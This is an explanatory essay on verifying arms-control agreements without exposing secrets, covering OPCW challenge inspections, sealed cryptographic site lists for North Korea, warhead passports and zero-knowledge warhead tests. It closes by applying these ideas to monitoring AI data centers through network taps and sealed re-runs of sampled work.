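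The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the procedure. The requesting state explains its suspicion and gives the site's coordinates, to the nearest second of arc (about 30 meters of latitude) if possible. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The OPCW's director-general picks the team, which can't include citizens of either state.

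The two sides then negotiate a perimeter. The requesting state proposes a line at least 10 meters outside any building, and the host can accept it or propose a wider one that encloses all of it. The host may take 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the site and another 72 to negotiate the line, after which the host's line stands. The deadline for letting inspectors in is the sum of the two, 108 hours, so they might wait four and a half days after entering the country to see anything.

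To keep the host from emptying the site in the meantime, the rules require it to start recording departing vehicles no later than 12 hours after the team arrives in the country. Inspectors take over the watch when they reach the perimeter, and may examine departing vehicles but not people or their private cars. These measures make some sense for drums of chemicals, which also leave residues. They would do little at a data center, where an operator can delete files or send them out by cable.

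Inside the perimeter, the host must allow as much access as it can but may protect anything unrelated to chemical weapons. This is the most developed form of managed access. The host can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with chemical weapons, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

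The host may also limit inspectors to a set number of buildings, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a site has 40 buildings and the inspectors may enter eight. If they choose at random and one building contains a weapons workshop, they have a 20 percent chance of finding it. If four buildings contain workshops, the chance that they enter at least one of the four rises to about 61 percent. The host doesn't know in advance which eight buildings the inspectors will pick, so it can't safely hide anything in any of the 40, yet 32 remain private.

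Samples could reveal a company's manufacturing secrets, so the host can restrict the analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. The result is close to a coarse claim. However, this restricted test would miss a new poison that isn't on the lists.

Inspectors may not record information that is clearly irrelevant, and must discard any they later find to be irrelevant. The visit lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The final report describes the findings in general terms, while an appendix with the details stays at the OPCW. The host sees a draft and can ask for deletions, but the OPCW's staff decide whether to make them.

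### Keeping the secrets afterwards

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* contains further rules. As at the IAEA, staff see only what their work requires, and the most sensitive plans need not leave the country. Staff must also, as far as possible, store confidential information in a form that does not identify the facility. The OPCW tells a state at least 30 days in advance which employees will be cleared to see information about it. If the state alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate and, in serious cases, can waive a guilty employee's immunity from prosecution.

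States still disclose quite a lot. The OPCW routinely passes each state's declarations to the other members. In a challenge inspection, its Executive Council, a body of member states, receives the site's coordinates, and the inspectors receive a scale map of every structure. The requesting state can send an observer, who sees only what the host permits but hears the team's findings as they emerge and can contact their own embassy throughout.

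Nobody knows how well this would work between enemies, because there is no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW has tested its secrecy rules on routine visits, where the host has usually declared the site and expects the inspectors, but not whether a suspicious government would accept that a covered cabinet holds nothing banned, or whether 108 hours is long enough to clear a building of evidence. States may have held back because they must supply the information behind their suspicion, which could expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. They may also fear looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

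### The removal of José Bustani

Much of this system depends on the director-general, who selects the challenge inspectors, can classify information as confidential and investigates leaks. In April 2002 the member states removed the first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, before his term ended, after the United States demanded it. According to the Brazilian legal news site Migalhas, the official reason was a lack of confidence in Bustani, who called that reason vague and accused the member states of bowing to political pressure.

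Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international organizations. In *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), the judges ruled for him, reasoning that officials whom governments can dismiss at will are vulnerable to pressure. By then the OPCW had a new director-general, and Bustani did not return. The ruling is debatable. *Casenote*, a legal commentary, observes that the head of such a body is more than an employee, and it is understandable that member states would want to replace a leader they no longer trust.

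The affair involved no known leak and no altered inspection result. But one powerful member was able to organize the removal of the person in charge of the secrets, and the legal remedy came more than a year too late to protect his independence. A successor would have seen that the same could happen to them.

### Would these rules have protected Iraq?

The limits on chemical weapons inspectors would have prevented some of what happened in Iraq. A challenge inspection lasts days, so there would have been no permanent camera network in which to hide antennas and no automated receivers left running for months. Routine inspections of declared chemical sites can involve continuous monitoring, however, so some opportunity to hide such equipment would remain. If the United States had requested the inspection, no Americans could have served on the team. Iraq could have cleared its offices and covered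 its computers, and UNSCOM would have collected less information on buildings that had nothing to do with weapons.

The OPCW also depends less on any one government to interpret its evidence. It sends samples to a network of laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). UNSCOM had no such alternative once the Americans controlled the decoding.

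But covering a computer does not stop an inspector from intercepting radio signals. The convention forbids inspectors to gather irrelevant information, and Ekeus's contracts forbade UN inspectors to report to their governments, but someone has to catch inspectors who break either rule. A government can recruit a foreign inspector as well as one of its own citizens, or ask an ally to request the inspection. Managed access also would not have hidden an inspected site's location and layout from an attacker with a source inside the team.

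Managed access would also have failed on the point that caused most of the trouble in Iraq, the role of Saddam's guards. It protects whatever is unrelated to the weapons, but the inspectors believed the guards were hiding the weapons. Iraq could have called every guard post a matter of national security, while UNSCOM called it evidence. An AI data center's power supply poses the same difficulty because it is both evidence of the center's size and a target for attack.

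UNSCOM would also have been less successful under stricter rules. Iraq moved banned equipment by truck while its agents radioed the inspectors' position from the road, and even surprise visits often failed to catch the convoys. With 108 hours to prepare, Iraq would have had plenty of time to move the equipment.

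## A sealed list of sites, designed for North Korea

Inspectors usually start from a list of sites that the inspected state has declared. In 2018 the United States wanted such a list from North Korea. Fortune (2018) reported that the two sides discussed a full declaration of the North's nuclear program in July. In October, Kim Jong Un refused to hand over a list of sites and weapons and asked instead for a declaration ending the Korean War, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea playing hardball with nuclear weapons list*.

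Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist who had visited the North's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon, thought the demand was a mistake. In *Why insisting on a North Korean nuclear declaration up front*, published by CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, he argued that Kim would see a complete account as "a targeting list for US military planners". The account would also be long, because Hecker divided the program into bomb fuel, weapons work and missiles, and thought each involved dozens of sites and hundreds of buildings. In 2008 the North had handed over 18,000 pages of operating records from Yongbyon, but the talks collapsed before anyone established whether they were accurate.

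*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed a way for North Korea to declare all its sites at the start of talks without revealing them to anyone. It would seal the full list, so that it couldn't change the entries later, and then open them one at a time as the talks progressed. Neither government is known to have taken up the idea.

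The idea goes back at least to 2005, when the National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons* suggested it for the United States and Russia and compared it to a sealed bid that nobody can open without the bidder's cooperation. States will not exchange detailed records until they trust each other, but they have little reason to trust each other until they have seen some. Sealing the records early gets around this, because a government has to decide whether to lie before it knows which entries its rival will check. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) adds that a state could later use its old sealed records to prove the history of a particular weapon.

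### One code for a whole country

The design uses commitments, the short codes that fix a hidden record. North Korea could make a single commitment to its whole list, but then it could open the list only all at once. Philippe and colleagues instead lay a grid over the map, from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and 124 to 131 degrees east, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude. A minute is a sixtieth of a degree, so the number of points is

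(7 × 60) × (6 × 60) = 151,200

Neighboring points are a little over a mile apart from north to south and a little under a mile from east to west.

Each point has its own key of 18 binary digits, or bits. The first nine bits give the number of steps east from the grid's northwest corner, and the last nine give the number of steps south. The southeast corner is 420 steps east (110100100) and 360 steps south (101101000), so its key is 110100100101101000.

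The key gives directions through a branching tree. Starting from the top, 0 means left and 1 means right, and after 18 turns the path ends at a leaf that belongs only to that place on the map. Every grid point has a leaf, whether or not it holds a site. Philippe and colleagues expect 100 to 200 sites, so more than 99.8 percent of the leaves would contain a commitment to an empty entry.

The empty leaves hide how many sites there are. They also let North Korea open the leaf for a particular point to prove that it has declared no site there. With an ordinary sealed list of 150 entries, it would have to open all 150 to prove this.

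### Opening one site

A tree with four sites shows how this works. H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The code is easy to compute, but nobody should be able to recover the text from it or find two texts with the same code.

```
A = H(site 1)    B = H(site 2)    C = H(site 3)    D = H(site 4)
E = H(A, B)      F = H(C, D)
Top = H(E, F)
```

North Korea publishes only Top. To open site 4, it hands over that site's entry together with C and E. The United States computes D from the entry, then F from C and D, then Top from E and F, and checks that the result matches the published code. (The original paper lists F in place of E among the things to hand over. This must be a slip, because the United States can work out F for itself but not E.)

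The United States now has two codes, C and E, from which it can learn nothing about the other three sites. In the full tree, North Korea would hand over 18 such codes of 256 bits each, or 576 bytes in total.

But C reveals nothing only if the United States can't guess what went into it. Suppose the entry for site 3 were just "missile base, active" with its coordinates. American analysts could write out a few thousand plausible entries, run each through H and see whether any produced C. Guessing would be even easier in the full tree, where almost every leaf is empty. They could hash "nothing here" and learn at once whether the point next to an opened site was empty too.

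Each entry, even an empty one, therefore needs its own random number, which North Korea keeps secret until it opens the entry. Each entry also includes a second random number, supplied by the inspectors, which proves that North Korea sealed the entry after receiving that number.

The scheme depends on the hash function, and hash functions can become insecure over time. The National Academies used SHA-1 as their example in 2005, and researchers later produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 code. A state that could do this with its declaration could change an entry after sealing it. If the function came into doubt, North Korea could seal the list again with a better one. That would stop it from changing entries, but it would not protect the secrecy of entries whose old codes the United States already held.

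### Inspecting in stages

Philippe and colleagues imagine starting with a freeze, in which North Korea would stop making bomb material and weapon parts, seal a list of what it has at each site and promise not to move anything between sites. Satellites could watch for movement. North Korea would then open an entry, and American inspectors would visit the site and compare what they found with the entry.

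The outer layer of each entry gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, plus a code for the inner layer. The inner layer gives the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could reveal a location early in the talks and the inventory only just before a visit. The inner layer needs a random number of its own, since the number of warheads is easy to guess.

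North Korea might prefer to choose the order in which it opens the entries, beginning with sites that everyone already knows about and opening more in return for concessions. This suits the diplomacy but gives the United States weak evidence, because honest entries for Yongbyon reveal little about the sites that North Korea saves for last.

Choosing sites at random is a much stronger check. If 15 of 150 entries were false, ten random visits would have a 66 percent chance of catching at least one, and 20 visits would have a 90 percent chance. But it isn't obvious how to choose entries at random from this tree, where about 999 leaves in every 1,000 are empty.

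Philippe's later version, an appendix in Göttsche and Glaser's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, offers a way around this. The state seals a list with one row for each weapon and renews it about every 48 hours. Inspectors pick a row at random, the state reveals which site that row refers to, and all movement there stops until the inspectors have counted the weapons. The state can add dummy rows to hide how many weapons it has, but inspectors will then pick some dummies.

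The escrow has no third-party certifier. The relying state inspects the sites itself. If the talks broke down after 60 visits, the United States would still have 60 confirmed locations. That would be better for North Korea than revealing all 150, but North Korea could not undo the disclosure of those 60.

### What a challenge gives away

Visits to listed sites cannot reveal a site that North Korea left off the list, so Philippe and colleagues rely on challenges. The United States names the coordinates of a suspected site, and North Korea opens the leaf for that point. If the site is on the list, both sides wait for a later inspection. If it isn't, North Korea has to admit inspectors to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. North Korea can't be sure which sites American intelligence has already found, so it has a good reason to list all its sites.

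The weakness is that an honest answer confirms a target. Suppose analysts think there is a 40 percent chance that a tunnel holds missiles. They name the tunnel, and North Korea opens the leaf, which lists a storage site. The United States already had the coordinates, but now it is nearly sure what the tunnel holds. That certainty has military value, as the choice of bombing targets in Iraq in 1998 showed.

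In Philippe's later version, the state can answer a challenge by opening only the part of the entry that contains the location. This hides the type of facility and its contents, but the United States still learns that the place is on a list of nuclear and missile sites.

A negative answer is also risky for North Korea. It leads to an inspection, so the United States could get into an unrelated military site by claiming to suspect it. If the analysts' coordinates were off by a mile, North Korea could truthfully answer that the point was empty when the real site was at a neighboring point, so the analysts would want to ask about the eight surrounding points as well.

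Philippe and colleagues do not discuss this leak or propose a limit on challenges. A limit is needed, because without one the United States could ask about all 151,200 points and read the whole list.

An annual quota is the obvious way to limit challenges. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each side up to ten inspections a year to check the number of warheads on missiles, with no more than two at any one base. Ten challenges a year would rule out mass questioning of North Korea, but over a decade the United States could still confirm 100 suspected sites, two-thirds of a list of 150, if its intelligence was good.

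A low quota also makes cheating safer. If the United States suspects 40 places and one of them is a site missing from the list, ten challenges chosen at random have a 25 percent chance of including it. Negotiators would have to weigh that chance against the targets that the challenges would confirm, and they might well haggle over the quota as the test ban negotiators did.

The agreement could instead penalize wasted challenges. For example, the United States might lose its next challenge whenever the place it named turned out to be on the list. This would discourage it from using challenges to confirm targets and would reward North Korea for listing sites honestly.

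A certifier could reduce the leak further. The United States would send it the coordinates, and North Korea would open the leaf only to the certifier. If the leaf was empty, the certifier would inspect the place. If the place was on the list, or the inspection found nothing that should have been listed, the certifier would report only that the place was accounted for, so the United States could not tell a declared missile base from an empty tunnel. But the United States might see the inspectors arrive by satellite, so the certifier would also have to visit some of the listed sites promptly. North Korea would also have to trust the certifier with the answers, which the original design avoids.

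### Proving that each move follows the rules

A sealed list describes one moment, which is why the freeze forbids movement. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) presents a protocol for American and Russian warheads, which do move. Each warhead has a "passport", and the owner adds an entry whenever a crew transports, repairs or dismantles the warhead. The entry records the time, place, operation and staff involved. It also includes the code of the previous entry, so nobody can rewrite an old entry undetected. The owner sends the other side only a commitment to each new entry.

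Each commitment comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows from the previous one under rules both states have agreed on, such as that dates must run forward and that a warhead can be taken apart only at certain sites. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, a rail journey between two Russian sites must take 72 to 80 hours, and a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia can't produce the usual proof, so it marks the entry as an exception and opens its explanation to the Americans, who can accept it or take the matter to a joint commission.

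These proofs enforce limits on what may happen to a warhead, but they don't show that the total number of warheads is below a cap. Philippe's list with one row per weapon is better for that, because the number of declared weapons can't exceed the number of rows.

The protocol also has challenges at agreed intervals, in which one side picks a commitment and asks for particular fields, such as the place and the operation. The answer can reveal more than those fields. If the United States discloses that an entry records maintenance at its Pantex plant in Texas, and opens the link to the previous entry, Russia can work out that the previous entry was also made at Pantex, because maintenance doesn't move a warhead. Russia could also compare the timing of commitments with satellite pictures.

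In tests on a single rented server, preparing a proof took about 37 minutes and checking it took a fortieth of a second. At 10,000 events a day, the rate Perry and Zhukov use in their storage estimates, the two states would need around 260 such servers running constantly, which a nuclear power could afford.

Neither government trusts the other's hash function, so they use one from each country and put the two codes side by side. This stops a state from changing its records as long as either function is sound. But secrecy requires both to be sound, because an attacker who could reverse either half would have the record. This weakness matters more for a target list than Perry and Zhukov suggest. Philippe and colleagues call for a way of combining functions that preserves both secrecy and protection against changes.

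No proof can show that the records are true. Perry and Zhukov reply that both countries would use their existing inventory databases, which they have strong reasons to keep accurate because a false entry could mean losing track of a warhead. But a state could keep an accurate database for itself and leave some warheads out of what it sends. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (2024), a follow-up to the policy study behind the protocol, proposes comparing the passports with data from sensors and from the equipment that handles warheads. An omitted warhead would then be harder to hide if it ever passed through a monitored site.

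### A sealed list of data centers

A state could seal a list of its AI data centers in the same way. A one-minute grid over the mainland United States would have about 5.2 million points, and opening one point would take 23 codes, compared with 18 for North Korea. The earlier sample certificate, which covers every "declared site", could then refer to the sites on the list sealed under a particular code. If a rival discovered an unlisted data center, the state could not add it to the list and claim that the certificate had covered it all along.

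The same layers would work well for AI data centers. The outer layer would give the location, and the inner ones the number of chips, the power supply and the cooling. A certifier checking the size of training runs might need the number of chips but not the cooling plans, which could stay sealed.

Satellites can already find large data centers, so confirming that one is on the list would tell a rival less about where to aim than confirming a site in North Korea would. Confirmation could still reveal that a particular building holds AI chips rather than ordinary servers.

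Where data centers cluster, several may share one grid point. A grid with a point every second of arc would separate most of them, but it would have nearly 19 billion points, too many to give each its own leaf. Philippe and colleagues mention other cryptographic structures that don't need an entry for every empty location. The grid also covers only one country, and a developer can rent chips in another.

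The freeze carries over least well to AI. Moving a warhead takes a vehicle, which a satellite might see. Moving a training run doesn't require one. Suppose a half-finished run takes up 10 terabytes. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, an operator could send it to another data center in about 13 minutes. A sealed list of where a state says its chips are can't establish where the work is being done. A certifier who visited the listed sites one after another could miss a run that the operator kept moving ahead of the visits.

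Unlike training runs, chips travel by truck, so the passport idea suits them better. A state could prove that each chip had gone only to sites on its sealed list. At 37 minutes per proof, 100,000 chips would take one machine about seven years, or 370 machines about a week. Perry and Zhukov think a more suitable hash function would greatly reduce this time.

Somebody would still have to check that the chips were at their recorded locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers sending inspectors or using chips that can attest to their own location. Neither method would show what the chips had been computing, so *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies commitments to records of the computing work.

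## Warhead tests that answer only yes or no

A warhead passport like the one Perry and Zhukov proposed can show where a crate has been, but not whether it holds a real warhead. Inspectors could check by measuring the gamma rays and neutrons coming through its walls. But the raw readings would reveal the amount and arrangement of uranium or plutonium in the weapon, which every nuclear-armed state keeps secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids those states from helping others to make nuclear weapons, so they can't show such readings to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons.

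Since the early 1990s, the usual solution has been an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only the kind of result agreed in advance. A radiation detector sends its readings to a sealed computer, which checks them against an agreed rule and turns on a green or red light.

The rule can test for an attribute, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the readings with a template, a recording from a warhead the inspectors already trust. Attribute tests are easier to agree on because they don't need a secret recording. But Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a fixed limit lets the host know exactly how much material it can remove and still pass. If the rule were "at least 2 kilograms", a state could take 1 kilogram out of a 3-kilogram core and still get a green light.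 Comparison with a template would probably reveal this, but somebody has to store the template securely between inspections.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to develop an information barrier together, the first such research collaboration between a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes their device, which showed green if the declared radioactive material was in the container and red if it was missing or there was too little of it. The device then deleted its data.

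The two countries tried out the device in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb called Odin. Britain played "Luvania", whose inspectors had to follow the bomb's core from one sealed container to the next. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the device four times and got the right answer each time. They reported high confidence that the objects Torland had declared went through the whole process, but they could not confirm that the first object was really an Odin bomb. The two governments call this the initialization problem.

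The exercise also gave both sides reasons to worry. Torland supplied all the equipment the inspectors used in the secure area, and nobody checked that it was genuine. Some of the inspectors' seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

A second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went worse. This time Britain hosted, with instructions to put security first. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts would not hand over plans of the building or discuss how the container was made. The Norwegian inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether the host could fool the detector, or how far to trust a green light, and they never settled on a way to inspect.

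By 2015 the device could test real plutonium. It checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which is high in material made for weapons, was above an agreed threshold. The developers tested it on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on internationally recognized standard samples in 2014. If the threshold were 10, samples with ratios of 12 and 16 would both turn the light green, so the light would not reveal the exact ratio. This works only if the threshold stays fixed, because inspectors who could repeat the test at 11, 12, 13 and so on would soon find the ratio.

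### Who had the device last?

The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that its answers are true. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. This sense of certification is different from certifying an AI program.

Either check is fairly easy on its own. In the early 2000s, American officials showed visiting Russian inspectors a green light to confirm that some hidden weapon components were real. The Americans had built the device and controlled the room, so they had little reason to fear a leak. But one of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, as Glaser recalled in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019).

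Whoever last had the measuring device in private could have altered it, so each side wants to be the last to examine it. The host could add a hidden switch that turns the light green, and the inspector could add a hidden memory or transmitter. After the measurement, the inspector would like to take the device apart, but the host does not want to give up a machine that has handled secret data. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that in thirty years of research no device had satisfied both sides at once.

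### Joint design, spare copies and an old chip

Britain and Norway tried to solve the problem by designing the device together from standard commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then examine the one removed. Afterwards they could examine every module except the one that processed the data, which is also the one that determines the color of the light. The developers wrote the software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in a language much closer to the processor's instructions, to see which version was easier to check. In 2015 the developers still described the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

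Random selection lets inspectors take devices apart without touching the one that handled the secret. Suppose the host brings ten copies, and the inspectors choose one for the measurement and take the other nine home. If the host has rigged one copy, the inspectors have a 10 percent chance of using it and a 90 percent chance of taking it home to examine. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspectors will use a rigged copy but can look for the fault in the other nine. Some designs for monitoring AI data centers also rely on redundant checking devices.

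Spare copies help only if the inspectors can recognize a rigged one. Modern processors, including AI chips, have billions of transistors, which makes a hidden change very hard to find. Kütt and Glaser therefore based their information barrier on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped and rebuilt the entire circuit. Kütt and Glaser also think it implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw in the processor to defeat a warhead test that nobody had yet designed.

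The old computer was powerful enough. It recorded 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes, sorted them by energy into 12 groups and compared each group's count, M, with the template's count, T:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

If the template has 10,000 counts in a group and the inspected object has 10,300, that group adds 9 to the total. Chance alone would add about 1 per group. Kütt and Glaser set the limit for a pass at a total of 100, which they called arbitrary. They measured a cobalt source 150 times, and the same source with a little cesium added another 150 times. The two sets of totals were clearly separate.

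The argument from the processor's age holds only if the chip really is an old 6502 and not a modern copy with something added. Kütt and Glaser suggest using X-ray microscopy to check. The argument also does not cover the two new circuit boards they had to build to connect the detector.

### Measuring without recording the secret

An information barrier still collects secret data and then has to protect it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a test that never records the secret, an idea that comes from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography.

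The test works like an X-ray, but with neutrons. A beam passes through the object to an array of detectors behind it, and fewer neutrons arrive where the object is thick or dense. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny liquid droplets. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a bubble that stays in the gel, so people can count the bubbles later and the detector needs no electronics. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe how the host would secretly put bubbles in the tubes beforehand.

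The two sides first agree on the number of bubbles a tube would collect with nothing in the beam, for example 1,000. The host knows that a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to make about 400 bubbles at one position and 700 at another, so it preloads the first tube with about 600 bubbles and the second with about 300. After the measurement, every tube contains about 1,000 bubbles. The inspector sees a blank picture and learns only what both sides already knew.

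The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. A random count that averages 400 varies by about √400, or 20. If the host preloaded exactly 600 bubbles every time, the final count would also vary by about 20, and an inspector who saw enough results could infer the 400. The preload must therefore vary randomly too, so that the final count varies by about √(400 + 600), or 32, just as it would with no object there.

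A dishonest host could prepare special tubes for a fake. Suppose the fake lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles at the first position. Tubes with a preload of 500 would then produce the expected total. But the host has to bring two sets of tubes, one for the inspected object and one for a trusted reference warhead, and the inspector decides which set goes with which object. The possible results are:

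| Preload | Object in the beam | Final count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600, made for the real warhead | Real warhead (400) | 1,000 |
| 500, made for the fake | Fake (500) | 1,000 |
| 600, made for the real warhead | Fake (500) | 1,100 |
| 500, made for the fake | Real warhead (400) | 900 |

In each round, a cheating host has a 50 percent chance that the inspector picks the pairing that hides the fake. Over five rounds with fresh tubes, the chance of escaping detection falls to 1 in 32. A host that is caught also reveals some of its secret, because the picture is no longer blank, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

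### The test with metal cubes

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The team used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminum in place of a warhead and hid them under an aluminum box. Seven detectors stood in a row behind the box. For each arrangement of cubes, the team added up ten exposures of about four minutes each, which gave an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

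They tested one matching arrangement and four fakes. For each, they calculated a score and the probability that a genuine item would score at least as badly by chance. Because there were seven detectors, a match should score around 7.

| Arrangement | Score | Probability for a genuine item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47 percent |
| Left and right swapped | 453.4 | Practically zero |
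| One steel cube added or removed | 132.7 and 87.8 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminum | 17.9 | 1.3 percent |

The last fake shows why the two sides have to agree on a pass mark in advance. If they were willing to reject 5 percent of genuine items, they would have caught it. If they were willing to reject only 1 percent, it would have passed. They could also repeat the test, which helps when there are many objects too. For n objects including the reference, Philippe and colleagues put the best chance of cheating successfully at

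1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

where β is the chance that a mismatched object and set of tubes pass anyway. With ten objects and a β of 10 percent, the chance is 19 percent. A second round with fresh tubes would cut it to about 4 percent.

The experiment was a good first demonstration, but it used a single beam energy, viewed the objects from only one side and involved no nuclear material. The secrecy was also not quite perfect, because the random variation depended slightly on the reference object. Philippe and colleagues expect the host could make this effect as small as it liked by measuring the reference more carefully.

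### Honest mistakes and empty boxes

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the protocol in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice but worried about what an honest mistake would reveal. If the object sits slightly out of line, its edges appear in the picture. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the whole preload and can work out the host's secret by subtraction. Even small errors could add up to a leak over many inspections. Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, but that too would expose part of the preload. Marleau and colleagues suggested mixing up the tubes before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspector would know something was wrong but not where.

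They also found no way to avoid the initialization problem. Even if all the objects the host presents are identical, they could all be empty boxes. The inspectors need at least one warhead that they have good reason to believe is real. Glaser and colleagues would pick one at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to put fakes on its own missiles. The inspectors would then have to keep track of that warhead for as long as they used it.

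Inspectors may be able to avoid measuring warheads at all. One arrangement in Podvig's *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025) would put the weapons and all the dismantling work in a closed zone. The state would declare only the total amount of nuclear material that went in, and inspectors would measure the material that came out, which would be in forms that reveal nothing about the weapons' design. Göttsche and Glaser likewise think states may find they can verify deep cuts without measuring warheads.

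### Why an AI certificate needs a scale

The zero-knowledge test establishes only that two objects are the same, but a relying state wants to know how close an AI program is to a threshold. Even if both states had a trusted record of a training run of exactly 10^26 operations, a run ten times smaller and a run ten times larger would both fail to match it, and only the larger one would be alarming. A mismatch could also reveal how the run differed from the reference, which the certified state may want to hide. In warhead tests, the warhead on a deployed missile can serve as the reference, but for a capability threshold there is no dangerous model that both states trust in the same way.

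Podvig's closed zone does measure quantities, but it works because any plutonium that goes in must come out. Inspectors can't check a computation this way, because it leaves no material to weigh once it finishes.

The British and Norwegian plutonium test is a better model for an AI certificate, because it measures a ratio and reports only whether that ratio is above a threshold. Both countries interpret the ratio the same way, and either can check the device against standard samples. Two states could probably agree on a similar test for the size of a training run, though they would have to decide whether a low-precision operation counts as much as a high-precision one. They could then test the measuring equipment on runs of known size. Capability has no natural unit, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another. The two states would have to choose the tests and agree on what the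 scores mean before either could learn anything from a green light.

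## Monitoring data centers with network taps and sealed records

A certifier can monitor a computation through its data traffic, even though the computation leaves no material to weigh. Requests, answers and files pass into and out of a group of AI chips over optical fiber, and a network tap can copy or fingerprint the data on the way. In 2026 Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, proposed a monitoring system based on such taps in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The certified state, as host, keeps the records of its traffic, and the relying state gets only signed codes. Computers in a sealed room, which in effect serve as the certifier, later re-run a random sample of the work and issue a result in an agreed form.

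Cankaya assumes that the host may be a government working with all its companies to cheat, and that the relying state may be an equally capable government that wants to steal the host's models. The proposal is a working draft, which Cankaya published partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes.

### From a request to a verdict

When a customer asks a chatbot to translate a letter, the request travels to a group of servers over a fiber-optic line, and the tap copies it. The tap also copies everything else on the line, including file transfers, maintenance logins and other customers' requests, and it cannot identify which bytes belong to the letter.

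The tap runs each batch of data through a hash function, the kind that would seal North Korea's list of sites, and signs the resulting code. It adds no time stamp, because the last digits could carry a hidden message. The codes leave on another fiber, and both states store them and note when they arrive. The host calculates the same codes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else. The host also keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it, and writes an index of which codes belong to which task. The batches have to be large and varied so that analysts can't guess their contents.

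Days or months later, the relying state picks some codes at random and sends them over a one-way link into a sealed room inside the data center. The host must supply the matching records. Computers in the room check that the records produce the same codes, reassemble the letter and its translation, and run the model again to see whether it gives the same translation. They then apply the agreed test, such as whether the work was training or whether the model was on an approved list. If every check passes, the result may contain only the codes the computers checked.

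A host that can't produce a record matching its code fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, the host may have lied about the work, or there may be a technical fault. If the computers in the room give different results, no result leaves the room and the two states have to investigate.

Re-running a model exactly is difficult because chips round numbers, so the result depends on the order in which they add them. If a chip keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 0.4. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. The host therefore has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya says only the last of these changes constantly while a model is answering requests, so the extra record-keeping is small. If the room accepted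 approximate matches instead, the host could hide messages in the differences.

### Why no chip needs the trust of both states

An old processor like Kütt and Glaser's won't work here, because re-running an AI model takes modern hardware, and hidden flaws in modern chips can be very hard to detect. Cankaya cites research in which changing the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon created a hidden flaw without altering the chip's layout.

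Cankaya therefore has each state rely on its own chips instead of trying to find one that both trust. The parts that both states have to trust are simple enough to inspect. A fiber splitter, which copies a signal, can be little more than strands of glass fused together, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. A one-way link can have a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other.

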